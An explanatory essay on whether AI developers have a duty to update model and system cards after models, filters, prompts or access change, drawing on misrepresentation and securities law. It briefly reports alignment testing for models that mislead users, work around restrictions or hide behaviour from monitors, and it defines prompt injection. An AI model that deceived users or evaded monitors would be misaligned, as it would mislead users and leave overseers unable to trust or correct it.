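# The duty to update AI system documentation that was true when published

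## What developers publish about a model, and how the model changes afterwards

A duty to update is an obligation to revise a statement that was true when made but has since become untrue or misleading. The idea comes from older law, but it also applies to artificial intelligence. Companies that develop AI models publish long descriptions of them, usually on the day of release, and then keep changing the models. Three months later, a description may no longer match how the model behaves.

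In the narrow sense, a "model" is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its output for a given input. Customers almost always use a system that combines the weights with instructions, filters, tools and routing added by a company. Developers' documents describe some mixture of the weights and the system, and either can change.

### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted a short standard form so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance scores. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the form's nine parts. The first three identify the model, its intended uses, and the "factors", which are the groups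 of people and the conditions for which results might differ. The next four give the performance measures, the test data, the training data, and the numerical results. The last two cover ethical questions, and warnings and advice to users.

Some model cards are still short, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), which covers the model's known limitations, the steps taken against them, and its safety performance. Google DeepMind says at the top that it may update its cards from time to time, for instance to add evaluations as it improves or revises a model. Readers therefore know that the model can change under the same name, but they have no promise that the card will be updated to match.

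For the most capable models, developers have expanded the short form into the system card, which reports a model's abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is 212 pages long. The two models have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

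After a summary and a few pages on training data, the card has seven long chapters. The first, on catastrophic risk, covers help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The next three cover the model's hacking ability, its handling of harmful requests, including those that touch on child safety and self-harm, and its safety when it acts as an agent, using tools on someone's behalf. The alignment chapter is the longest, at 49 pages, and in it Anthropic reports whether the model misleads users, works around restrictions, or could hide its behavior from monitors. The other two chapters cover the model's possible welfare and its benchmark scores. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final snapshots, the versions it was about to ship. Some of the weapons tests used an earlier version without refusal training, because refusals would have hidden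 what the model could do.

A safety framework is a more general document, setting out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached that threshold and responds with real-time filters, access controls, a bounty for people who find ways past the filters, and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that the framework therefore requires safeguards even while only OpenAI's own staff use the model.

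The system card applies the framework to one model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, each covering all of its models. The August 2026 report assesses risk as of July 15, and each later system card explains how a new model changes that assessment. To learn the company's current view of the risk, a reader has to read the latest risk report and every system card published since.

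A usage policy is written for the people who use a model. Anthropic's sets out prohibited uses and adds requirements for high-risk ones. Anthropic also tests how its models handle requests in the areas the policy covers, and includes this testing in the system card. But a usage policy is a rule in force, so people expect it to apply beyond the day the company published it.

### Who reads them

Business customers are the most obvious readers. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* refers buyers to the system card for safety results. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it hoped fuller information would help developers build responsible applications on the model. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' messages can look up how it responds to talk of suicide. A software firm that plans to have an agent work on its code can look up how well the model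 resists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read.

It is harder to establish how much such readers rely on the documents. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This is some evidence that documentation influences choices, but weaker evidence that anyone acted on a particular sentence, since a full card may simply make a model look well maintained.

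Governments also read these documents and have asked for them. In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on major public models more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations and significant limitations. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report, Fortune (2025) described the omission as going back on that promise. Statutes have since made some of this reporting mandatory. Anthropic now maintains a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and for the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. A model card helps officials decide what to ask a company and whether to look further, which is close to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind when they listed policy makers and regulators among their readers.

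Researchers and independent commentators use system cards to check the developer's conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next Anthropic card almost section by section, two days after its release. He agreed that the model fell short of the higher biological threshold and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low. He rejected Anthropic's judgment that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Outsiders can compare that estimate with a criterion Anthropic published in the card for Mythos 5.1, which gave the absence of a sustained twofold speed-up as one of two reasons for judging that model to be below the threshold.

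The full card for GPT-6 Astra is 212 pages long, and members of the public have the least use for a document of that length. OpenAI also published a short safety overview, and a parent could use either one to see how the company tests its protections for users under 18. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* records a concern that such documentation serves practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

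### What can change after publication

The deepest change a developer can make to a released model is to train its weights further, to fix a fault or improve its manner, and it may keep the model's name when it does. OpenAI allows for this in the Astra card. The card's scores for earlier models may differ from those published at launch, because they may come from later versions than the ones tested then. OpenAI also notes that some of the difference will be noise in the tests.

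Customers can change the weights as well, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. A customer can do this through a service the developer hosts or, if the developer has released the weights, on its own machines. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page refers to a separate timeline for its self-serve fine-tuning, which suggests that the company is restricting the hosted option, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

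Changes that leave a model's weights alone can still matter a good deal. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the weights had not changed, and three separate changes to the product had caused the trouble. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model spends thinking before it answers, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze when the model thought for a long time. Another problem, which Anthropic fixed on April 10, affected two models. According to Anthropic's own account, on April 16 it added an instruction to make answers less wordy to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's words. Together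 with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. By then it had affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Developers often change system prompts for ordinary reasons. OpenAI did so on January 22, 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But system prompts also contain safety instructions. Anthropic found in its tests of Mythos 5.1 that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A business that connects its own software to the same weights and writes its own prompt cannot assume it will get the same result.

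The amount of computation a model uses per answer can also increase. OpenAI introduced a "max" level of reasoning effort with its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and a developer could add such a setting to a model already on sale. Most of the benchmark scores on the Fable 5.2 product page come from the highest effort available, so a customer who uses a lower setting gets a slightly different product from the one the table describes.

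Filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and can block them. Developers tighten them when someone finds a way through and loosen them when they block too many harmless requests. Anthropic loosened the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 for this reason after the model's release in June 2026. The changelog in the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated two days after the card itself, also records a revised description of a different safeguard. For a virologist, filters are the only difference between Fable and Mythos, which gives some idea of what filters can do.

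Filters may also send a request to another model instead of blocking it. In most Claude applications, a question to Fable 5.2 that triggers the cybersecurity filter goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one that triggers the biology filter goes to Opus 5. If Anthropic changed a filter's sensitivity or the model it redirects to, the user's experience would change even though Fable's weights had not.

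New tools extend what a model can do. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI updated the web search tool that developers can attach to its models so that it could return images. OpenAI took a larger step with "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. It added an appendix about them to the Astra card on September 29, when the card was 26 days old.

Finally, a developer can give more people access to the same system. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had expanded the programs through which biomedical researchers and security teams apply for Mythos. The card for Mythos 5.1 had described access with looser cybersecurity safeguards as coming "in the near future", and by November security teams could apply for it. Wider access doesn't change a model's test scores, but it can weaken a risk judgment that depended on who the users were.

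### Snapshots and aliases

Whether a customer notices a change in the weights depends partly on the name its software uses to call the model. A snapshot is one fixed version, and an alias is a product name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* shows that an alias and a snapshot can have names of the same form. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". The name "claude-sonnet-4-6" also has no date, but it identifies a snapshot. From the 4.6 generation onward, Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and gives any new version a new name. Anthropic describes the belief that these dateless names lead to the latest version as a common misconception.

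"chat-latest" is an alias that OpenAI points to newer models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released it on May 5, 2026 and moved it to new snapshots on May 28, June 24 and August 6. Through June, the alias referred to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI changed the description as well as the model, redefining the alias as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI recommends that businesses use a different model for production work.

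Anthropic's guarantee for a snapshot covers the model's weights, but the company notes that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior under the same model name, even for customers who have pinned a snapshot.

A developer's statement about a model may be true when published but become untrue or misleading after a later change to the weights or the system around them. Does the developer then have a duty to update the statement, and if so, when does that duty arise and who must carry it out?

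## When a true statement becomes a misrepresentation

English judges answered an older form of this question in disputes over sales, and courts in the United States, Scotland and Australia apply similar rules. Someone selling a business can usually keep quiet about its faults, as long as nothing he says is false. A false statement of fact that leads the buyer to enter the contract is a misrepresentation, and the buyer has a remedy. A statement that was true when the seller made it but false by the time the buyer signed does not fit neatly under either rule.

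### The doctor's practice

In January 1934, while trying to sell his medical practice, Dr O'Flanagan truthfully told the buyer's side that it took in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by May the takings had dropped to £5 a week, about an eighth of the earlier rate. The buyer, Mr With, signed the contract unaware of the drop and took over a practice that had almost ceased to exist.

With asked a court to undo the sale. LawTeacher's *With v O'Flanagan* (2021) recounts that the claim failed at trial because the statement had been true when the doctor made it. The judge also pointed out that this was an ordinary sale. The parties must volunteer every important fact only in a few kinds of contract, such as insurance.

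The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *With v O'Flanagan* (1936). Lord Wright gave two grounds, either of which allowed With to get out of the contract. The first was that O'Flanagan, having told With about the takings, had a duty to tell him when they collapsed. The second was that a statement made to bring about a contract is a "continuing representation", meaning that the law treats its maker as still making it until the other person acts on it. On that view, O'Flanagan was in effect still telling With in May that the practice earned £2,000 a year, which was false by then.

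Later courts have used both. Estates Gazette reported a dispute over a landlord's stated plans for his property, in which an appeal court held that his letter was a continuing representation or, alternatively, that the tenant could expect to hear if he changed his mind. The choice made no difference there, or in With's case, because the landlord and the doctor each knew what had changed. It matters when the speaker does not know, because a duty to tell someone about a change seems to require knowing about it, whereas a continuing statement can become false without anyone noticing. Romer LJ, who sat with Lord Wright, stated a narrower rule that included the speaker's knowledge.

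The duty to speak came from an earlier case, *Davies v London and Provincial Marine Insurance* (1878), in a passage the Alberta Court of Appeal still quoted in 1982. Fry J described two negotiators. One says something false that he believes, and then discovers the mistake. He must put it right, an obligation now called a duty to correct. The other says something true that later becomes untrue, and "the person who knows it has become untrue" must disclose the change. Fry J added that the mistaken negotiator might well have been free to say nothing. The duty comes from having spoken, so a seller who never mentions his takings does not have to disclose that they have fallen.

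### A buyer who did not exist yet

The idea of a continuing statement has proved to apply beyond facts like those in With's case. The owners of a grouse moor at Castle Grant, in Scotland, wanted a tenant who would invest in it. In September 2006 a prospective tenant, Alistair Erskine, worried that the season's shooting would leave too few birds to breed. The estate's chief executive emailed him population estimates to reassure him. The estimates came from counts in the parts of the moor with the most grouse, so they were far too high for the moor as a whole.

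Erskine went ahead and set up a partnership called Cramaso to hold the lease, which was formed on November 16, more than six weeks after the email. When Cramaso sued, two Scottish courts ruled against it, reasoning that the estate could not have owed it a duty of care at the time of the email. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Lord Reed (2014), in *Cramaso LLP v Ogilvie-Grant, Earl of Seafield and Others*, explained that the lower courts had looked at the wrong moment, because the estate had kept negotiating with the new partnership without withdrawing what it had told Erskine. By doing so, it had implicitly repeated the claim to Cramaso and taken responsibility for its accuracy.

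The trial judge found the email in *Cramaso* careless but honest. It was wrong from the start, so the case did not involve a true statement that became false, but Lord Reed wrote that the same continuing responsibility covers statements that are true at first and false by the time of the contract. He also relied on *Briess v Woolley* (1954), in which a shareholder had lied to a buyer before the other shareholders authorized him to negotiate for them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the other shareholders liable as well, because he never corrected the lie after he began acting for them.

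This supports only a limited conclusion. Erskine was still the person reading the emails and was still negotiating with the same people over the same moor. The statement continued to apply after one party to the negotiation changed its legal form, which is very different from a statement in a document continuing to apply to anyone who happens to read it.

### The American rule

American courts often look to the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers, sets out the common law as numbered rules. Section 551(2)(c) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers a party to a business transaction who made a statement that was true, or that he believed to be true. If he later gets information that he knows will make it untrue or misleading, he must take reasonable care to tell the other party before the deal closes. If he fails to, he is liable as if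 he had said that the undisclosed fact did not exist. The rule covers both the duty to update a statement that was true and the duty to correct one that was mistaken. The Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* will supersede the second when it is complete.

Courts have applied the section, or the principle behind it, mostly to sales. In *Bergeron v. Dupont* (1976), a New Hampshire seller's agent had assured the buyer that certain systems on the property were in satisfactory condition. After later tests, an official engineer told the seller that he might need new ones. The court rejected the seller's argument that he had learned nothing new that mattered. In *Edwin Welsh v. William M. Mounger, II* (2004), the Mississippi Supreme Court said the duty is owed to the other party before the deal is complete, and cited an earlier case in which it had called such silence "in effect a fraud".

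The word "party" in section 551 can limit whom the section covers. In *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981), a bank that had lost more than $100,000 relied on section 551 in its claim against an accounting firm, but the trial judge found that the accountants were not parties to the transaction. A company that publishes a description of its product is clearly a party when it sells to a customer, but many people who read the description never buy anything from the company.

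### Undoing a contract and proving fraud

With wanted the court to rescind the contract, which means to cancel it and put both sides back where they started. A buyer can obtain this even for an entirely innocent misrepresentation, so With did not have to show that O'Flanagan was dishonest. Damages usually require more. In England, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes a speaker pay damages unless he had reasonable grounds to believe his statement, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. Someone whose statement was true in January but who then stopped checking it would have difficulty meeting that test.

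Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on the speaker's state of mind, which American lawyers call scienter. In the leading English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had published a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power. It needed official consent, which the directors honestly expected but for the most part did not get, and an investor, Sir Henry Peek, sued them. The House of Lords held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly (without caring whether it is true). The directors had believed their statement. The Lords also said that carelessness can be evidence of fraud but is not itself fraud if the belief was honest.

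Courts have found fraud when someone stayed silent instead of updating a statement, even though the test seems to assume that somebody says something false. The In-House Lawyer describes a 2011 case in which a company called Hampson was selling a subsidiary. Hampson had forecast that one customer would continue to bring in roughly 34–40% of the subsidiary's turnover. On April 30, 2010, the customer told Hampson's chief executive that it was leaving. He realized this made the business "unsaleable", but he told neither the buyer nor the subsidiary's own managers, who went on presenting optimistic forecasts for another eight weeks. The buyer completed the purchase on June 23 and received the customer's termination letter later that day.

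Field J found fraud because the chief executive knew that events had made the forecasts false and kept quiet so that the buyer would go on relying on them. The buyer did not have to prove that he also knew he had a legal duty to correct them. Hampson appealed, but the parties settled first, and the buyer kept the business and received £1.5 million in damages.

A 2009 case involved a smaller change. An architecture firm told a developer who would lead its team, but the team leader resigned before the developer signed the contracts. Fenwick Elliott's *Fitzroy Robinson Ltd v Mentmore Towers Ltd & Ors* (2009) reports that the firm's chief executive withheld news of the resignation for fear that the developer would go elsewhere. The firm told the developer in November 2006, about six months after the developer signed. The judge found fraud here too, although the developer's only likely loss was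 part of the fees it owed.

Not every judge has agreed that this kind of silence is dishonest. In the notes to *Pre-Contractual Misrepresentation and the Limits of the Principle in With v. O'Flanagan*, Bigwood (2005) cites a 1994 English decision that held otherwise, and sides with its critics. He also cites John Cartwright, the author of a textbook on misrepresentation, for the rule that a speaker commits fraud only if he knows about the change and realizes what it means for the statement he has already made. A person who has forgotten the statement does not commit fraud. In a large company, the engineer who makes a change and the colleague who remembers what the company published may never speak to each other, which could make fraud difficult to prove even when the published statement is plainly wrong.

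Criminal law has also treated a statement that was true when made as a misrepresentation once it became false. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ray* (1973), a man ordered a restaurant meal, expecting to borrow the money for it from a companion. After eating, he decided not to pay, waited at the table until the waiters had left the room, and ran. Magistrates convicted him of obtaining an advantage by deception, an appeal court quashed the conviction, and the House of Lords restored it. He had represented by ordering that he meant to pay, which was true at the time. LawTeacher's *Obtaining Property By Deception Cases* explains that he kept making that representation after it had become false by staying in his seat like any other customer. Casemine's *Deception Through Continuing Representation in Evasion of Debt* notes that the judges had *With v O'Flanagan* before them, so a rule about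 selling businesses contributed to his conviction.

Lord Reid (not the Lord Reed of the grouse moor case) dissented. "Deception, to my mind, implies something positive," he wrote, and he saw nothing positive in waiting for a chance to leave. He has a point, since the majority had to treat sitting still as a kind of conduct. But the waiters left the room because they took the diner for an ordinary customer, and the diner was counting on that. The argument for punishing him would be weaker if he had merely forgotten his wallet and sat there wondering what to do.

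### Whether the speaker has to know

Bigwood is mainly concerned with the speaker who never learns that his statement has become false. Suppose a seller truthfully tells a buyer that his car is undamaged. A tree falls on it overnight, and the next morning they sign the contract by post before either has seen the car. Several textbook writers hold that the seller has made an innocent misrepresentation, because his statement continued to apply until the buyer acted on it, and by then it was false.

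Bigwood thinks this confuses a misrepresentation with bad luck. In his view, a person is liable only if he is responsible for leaving the false statement in place, and he is responsible only if his failure to withdraw it is connected to a choice he made or could fairly have made. The car's owner had no such choice. He and the buyer share a mistake, and the law on mistaken contracts should decide the outcome. The buyer may also have another way out of the contract, because courts sometimes read an offer to sell as conditional on the goods staying in much the same state until the buyer accepts.

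Bigwood explains the idea with a golf comparison taken from the American scholar W. P. Keeton. A golfer hits the ball toward an empty green, and another player then climbs out of a bunker into its path. The golfer did nothing wrong in hitting the ball, but he still has to shout a warning because he set it in motion. Nobody would blame him, however, for failing to warn a player he could not have seen.

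Much of the article is about what the older cases decided. Judges and textbooks cite several of them for the view that a statement continues regardless of what its maker knows, but most of those cases concerned statements that were false from the start. A lie does continue in a fairly plain sense, since the liar knows the truth all along and can stop at any time. Bigwood also questions what a listener is entitled to assume. Saying that a statement "continues" leaves open whether the buyer might take the seller to be promising that nothing has changed, or only that nothing has changed as far as the seller knows.

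The law is strict with people who are innocently wrong at the start, which is a difficulty for Bigwood. If a seller says the roof is sound and it has a hidden leak, the buyer can rescind, however careful the seller was. It is odd to deny rescission if the leak began a week later. Bigwood replies that anyone who makes a statement takes the risk that he is mistaken when he makes it. But someone who describes a changeable thing months before the sale arguably also takes the risk that it will change. Bigwood's argument seems strongest for damages, where the court makes a person pay for something he did. It is less convincing for rescission, where neither side may be at fault and one of them must bear the loss.

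He would also hold responsible a speaker who deliberately ignores the facts, and he is inclined to include one who ought to have known them. Someone with special access to the facts may even have to keep checking them. In an Australian case he cites, a seller's agent advertised cattle as suitable for breeding, but their health changed before the sale. The court held that the agent's failure to find out whether they had become infected was at least reckless. An AI developer that changes its own model is much more like the agent than like the man whose car was under the tree.

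### Four conditions

Together, the cases support a duty to update a statement when four conditions hold: the statement is still in effect, it has become materially untrue, its maker knows this or is reckless about it, and someone is still relying on it. When all four hold, silence can amount to fraud. A buyer who only wants to cancel a contract may not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, depending on which view of the car case is right.

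A statement remains in effect, or "speaks" in legal terms, until something ends it. According to the New Law Journal's *Misrepresentation* (2010), a judge that year identified three ways this can happen: the deal may close, the deal may change so much that the statement no longer matters, or something else may put the statement out of the listener's mind. The speaker can also withdraw the statement, or limit it from the start with an expiry date or an effective disclaimer. Lord Reed listed both limits among the reasons a speaker might owe no duty of care. If the speaker sets no limit, Bigwood notes, the statement lasts for a reasonable time. Courts usually presume that a statement made during a negotiation survives until the contract, but this presumption is about how people behave, and evidence in a particular case can rebut it.

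The change must also be material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. In *The Law of Contracts*, an older American treatise, Page gives examples of changes that are material and changes that are not. A seller who has shown a buyer where a stream crosses his land must tell him if the stream starts rapidly cutting away its bank, but someone who has described his finances need not report a slight change in them. The English cases give little guidance on a fall of 10%, because the changes in them were mostly enormous. O'Flanagan lost nearly all of his income, and Hampson's subsidiary was about to lose its second-largest customer.

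*Derry v Peek* supplies the test for the state of mind that fraud requires, and the cattle case shows that ignorance is no defense for a speaker who did not care to look. The speaker is judged by what he knew, or chose not to find out, when the other person acted, so O'Flanagan's honesty in January did not help him in May.

Finally, someone must still be relying on the statement. In *Briess v Woolley*, the House of Lords held that the wrong of deceit is complete when the listener acts on an uncorrected statement that is false at that date. With would have had no complaint if the doctor had fallen ill the week after the sale, or if With had learned about the illness from a patient and signed anyway. Page adds that a speaker need not report a change if he does not know that the other person relied on what he said. In a negotiation between two people, the speaker usually knows this because the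 other person asked.

### One listener and an end date

These conditions are easiest to apply to the kind of dispute they came from. O'Flanagan had a single buyer, With, and could have written to him. The duty would have ended on the day With signed the contract. A publisher who puts a document on a public website cannot identify all its readers, and there is no set date when they will all have stopped relying on it.

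Courts have long worried about this. In *Cramaso*, Lord Toulson quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's warning against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". That warning was about carelessness. In deceit cases, courts have instead limited the class by asking whom the statement was for. In his lecture *Careless Whispers and (Sweet) Little Lies* (2025), David Foxton, a judge of England's Commercial Court, cited *Peek v Gurney* (1873), in which the House of Lords distinguished between people whom a prospectus had invited to subscribe for new shares and people who later bought those shares from other investors. The prospectus was aimed only at the first group. Judges sometimes call a statement "exhausted" or "spent" once it has served its original purpose. Foxton thinks there must be some limit on how long a representation continues,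 but that "formulating what it should be is not straightforward".

A public document can still give rise to a duty. In *Fischer v. Kletz* (1967), a New York federal court let a claim go forward against auditors who had certified the figures in a company's annual report and then kept quiet after discovering that the figures were false, though that case concerned a duty to correct figures that were wrong from the start. A company can also make a published statement to a particular party. If an AI developer's sales team sends a hospital the system card during contract negotiations and, before the hospital signs, the developer weakens a safeguard that the card describes, the case looks very much like *With v O'Flanagan*.

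A customer who found the card alone and signed up online is in a weaker position. The card was probably meant for people like him, but the developer does not know that he read it, let alone which part persuaded him. Most such customers also pay by the month or by usage, so there is no single contract date after which a change no longer matters. Each renewal could count as a new decision based on the old card, so that the duty lasts as long as the subscription. Or the duty might end when the customer first signs up. With's purchase of a medical practice does not settle the question, because it was a single transaction.

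## Statements made to investors

Investors act on a listed company's public statements every trading day. Courts in the United States have therefore had to decide what the company owes investors when later events make one of those statements inaccurate.

Most of the cases arise under Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. A company breaks the rule by making an untrue statement of a material fact, or by leaving out a material fact whose absence makes its other statements misleading. An investor who sues must also prove scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness), reliance and a loss.

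The Supreme Court made reliance much easier to prove in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). It let courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so that anyone who trades at that price relies on those statements, even without having read them. It therefore matters less here than in the older cases about sales that the company doesn't know who its readers are. Courts still disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made.

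### Correcting and updating

The clearest refusal to impose a duty to update came from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Co.* (1995). Cummins had redesigned its diesel truck engines to meet new emissions limits. Robert Stransky, a shareholder, alleged that the company spoke optimistically about its warranty costs, then kept quiet as problems with the new engines drove them up. The court separated two duties that section 551 of the Restatement treats together.

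The court accepted the duty to correct, which requires a company that finds an honest mistake in a factual statement to correct it within a reasonable time. If Cummins had published its warranty costs for 1988 and then found an arithmetic error, it would have had to publish the right figure. The court declined to adopt a duty to update, which would have covered projections that were reasonable when made but became untrue because of later events.

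Its main reason was the wording of Rule 10b-5, which tests statements in light of the circumstances "under which they were made". On that reading, later events cannot make an honest statement fraudulent. The judges also did not want securities law to act as a "Monday Morning Quarterback", criticizing companies in hindsight. This second reason seems weaker, because an investor who argues for updating blames the company for staying silent after it learned that its forecast no longer held, not for making the forecast.

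The same court applied this reasoning to an official filing in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001). Abbott, which made medical tests, filed its annual report on March 9, 1999. Eight days later the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening serious consequences if it did not fix its quality control, and Abbott eventually paid a $100 million fine. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that the company did not have to amend the report, because a statement can be "corrected" only if it was incorrect when made. He explained that American companies must report at set intervals and may keep silent between reports unless a specific law requires them to speak.

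### The courts that accept a narrow duty

Other appeals courts accept a duty to update in principle but seldom find that a company has broken it. The First Circuit considered the duty in a case about Polavision, an instant home-movie system that Polaroid struggled to sell. In a quarterly report in late 1978, Polaroid told shareholders that the product's costs had reduced its earnings. It also had its Austrian supplier stop production but did not announce this. A jury found for investors who had bought shares in early 1979.

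The full appeals court overturned the verdict in *Backman v. Polaroid Corp.* (1990). Polaroid's report had been accurate and remained so, since the costs of a past quarter don't change. But the judges acknowledged that some statements have "a forward intent and connotation" on which people may be expected to rely. If the facts behind such a statement change, the company may have to say more.

The leading case in New York's Second Circuit concerned Time Warner, which owed more than $10 billion after the merger that created it in 1989. The company campaigned publicly for "strategic partners" to invest billions of dollars. When the talks went poorly, it began to consider selling new shares instead, which would dilute existing shareholders' holdings. It proposed such a sale on June 6, 1991, and by June 12 its share price had fallen from $117 to $94. Investors who had bought during the previous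 six months sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

Chief Judge Newman (1993), in *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation*, considered the company's silence about the talks separately from its silence about the share sale. On the talks, he agreed that a company may have to update an opinion or projection that later events have made misleading. But Time Warner had expressed only the hope that any company has when it enters negotiations. No named executive had given a date for a deal or called one likely, so the statements did not become misleading when the talks stalled.

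The share sale troubled Newman more. He wrote that a company does not have to disclose news just because investors would be keenly interested in it. But Time Warner had told the public its goal and how it planned to reach it. Once it was seriously considering a different method with the opposite effect on the share price, its earlier statements could mislead. The court let that claim proceed.

In November 1993, Burlington Coat Factory's chief accounting officer said he was "comfortable with" analysts' forecasts that the retailer would earn between $1.20 and $1.30 a share that year. Earnings fell short. In *In re Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997), the Third Circuit held that a company has no duty to update an ordinary earnings forecast, because the forecast implies only that the company made it in good faith and on a reasonable basis. An investor would have to show that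 the forecast also contained a factual claim that stayed "alive" in investors' minds as a continuing representation.

Later that year, in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats Co.* (1997), the same court decided that a company might have made such a claim. Quaker Oats had told shareholders that its guideline was to keep debt in the "upper-60 percent range" of its total capital. It then agreed to buy the drinks company Snapple for $1.7 billion, mostly with borrowed money, which took the ratio to about 80%. The judges let the shareholders' suit over the guideline go ahead because a jury could find that investors were entitled to treat it as current until Quaker told them otherwise.

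### Why most statements escape

Companies have no duty to update vague optimism, because later events can't contradict it. Time Warner, for example, could still hope to find good partners after months of bad meetings. Investors also know that executives praise their own companies' prospects, and courts assume that investors discount this praise. The Second Circuit applied this idea generously in a 1998 case about IBM, whose executives had said in 1992 that they saw no need to cut the dividend. IBM cut it a few months later. The court treated the remarks as opinions that IBM had no duty to update, although a retired shareholder living on the dividend might have taken them as more than opinions.

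Plain historical facts are definite enough, but they create no duty to update because they describe something finished. This test is stricter than the one in *With v O'Flanagan*, where the seller's figure for his past takings counted as a continuing representation. The rules probably differ because the buyer in *With* had one figure and was about to pay a price based on it, whereas shareholders regularly receive new figures and know that old ones go out of date.

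That leaves specific statements about a company's current plan, limit or policy that a reader would expect to last. The disagreement between the courts could decide a case about such a statement. The Seventh Circuit would probably have rejected the claim against Quaker unless the guideline was already out of date when the company last repeated it, while the Third Circuit was willing to consider what happened afterwards.

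### Silence and half-truths

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a duty to update exists, but it decided a related question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil and other liquids. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a strict limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for storing that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that it had lost storage business, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell about 41%.

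Moab, an investor, pointed out that SEC rules require companies to report known trends of this kind, and argued that Macquarie's failure to do so was itself a fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the argument. She held that the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is an accurate statement that leaves out something critical. In her example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it, and tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert.

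How this affects the duty to update is unclear. A company that conceals a change has usually said something earlier on the subject, so its silence is not a pure omission in Sotomayor's sense. But an investor now has to identify the statement that the silence makes misleading, and can't win by showing only that the change was important. The rule also still contains the words "were made", and a court that agrees with *Stransky* can keep relying on them.

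### The safe harbor and its gap for new listings

Congress gave forward-looking statements some protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under this "safe harbor", investors can't win a private suit over a projection or plan if the company identified it as forward-looking and added meaningful cautions. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Congress specified that nothing in the safe harbor imposes a duty to update. That provision doesn't abolish a duty that courts find elsewhere, but a company could fairly cite it as a sign that Congress was reluctant to create one.

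The statutory safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Courts may still give weight to clear warnings printed beside a projection under an older, judge-made doctrine.

An IPO also brings a stricter form of liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material error in its registration statement, the document it files to sell the shares, even if nobody intended to deceive. It is also liable for leaving out facts that the law required it to include, so the kind of pure omission that did not create liability in *Macquarie* can do so here. Courts judge the document as of the date it takes effect, usually just before the sale. If the facts change between the first filing and that date, the company has to amend. Later events don't create liability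 under section 11 if the document was accurate when it took effect.

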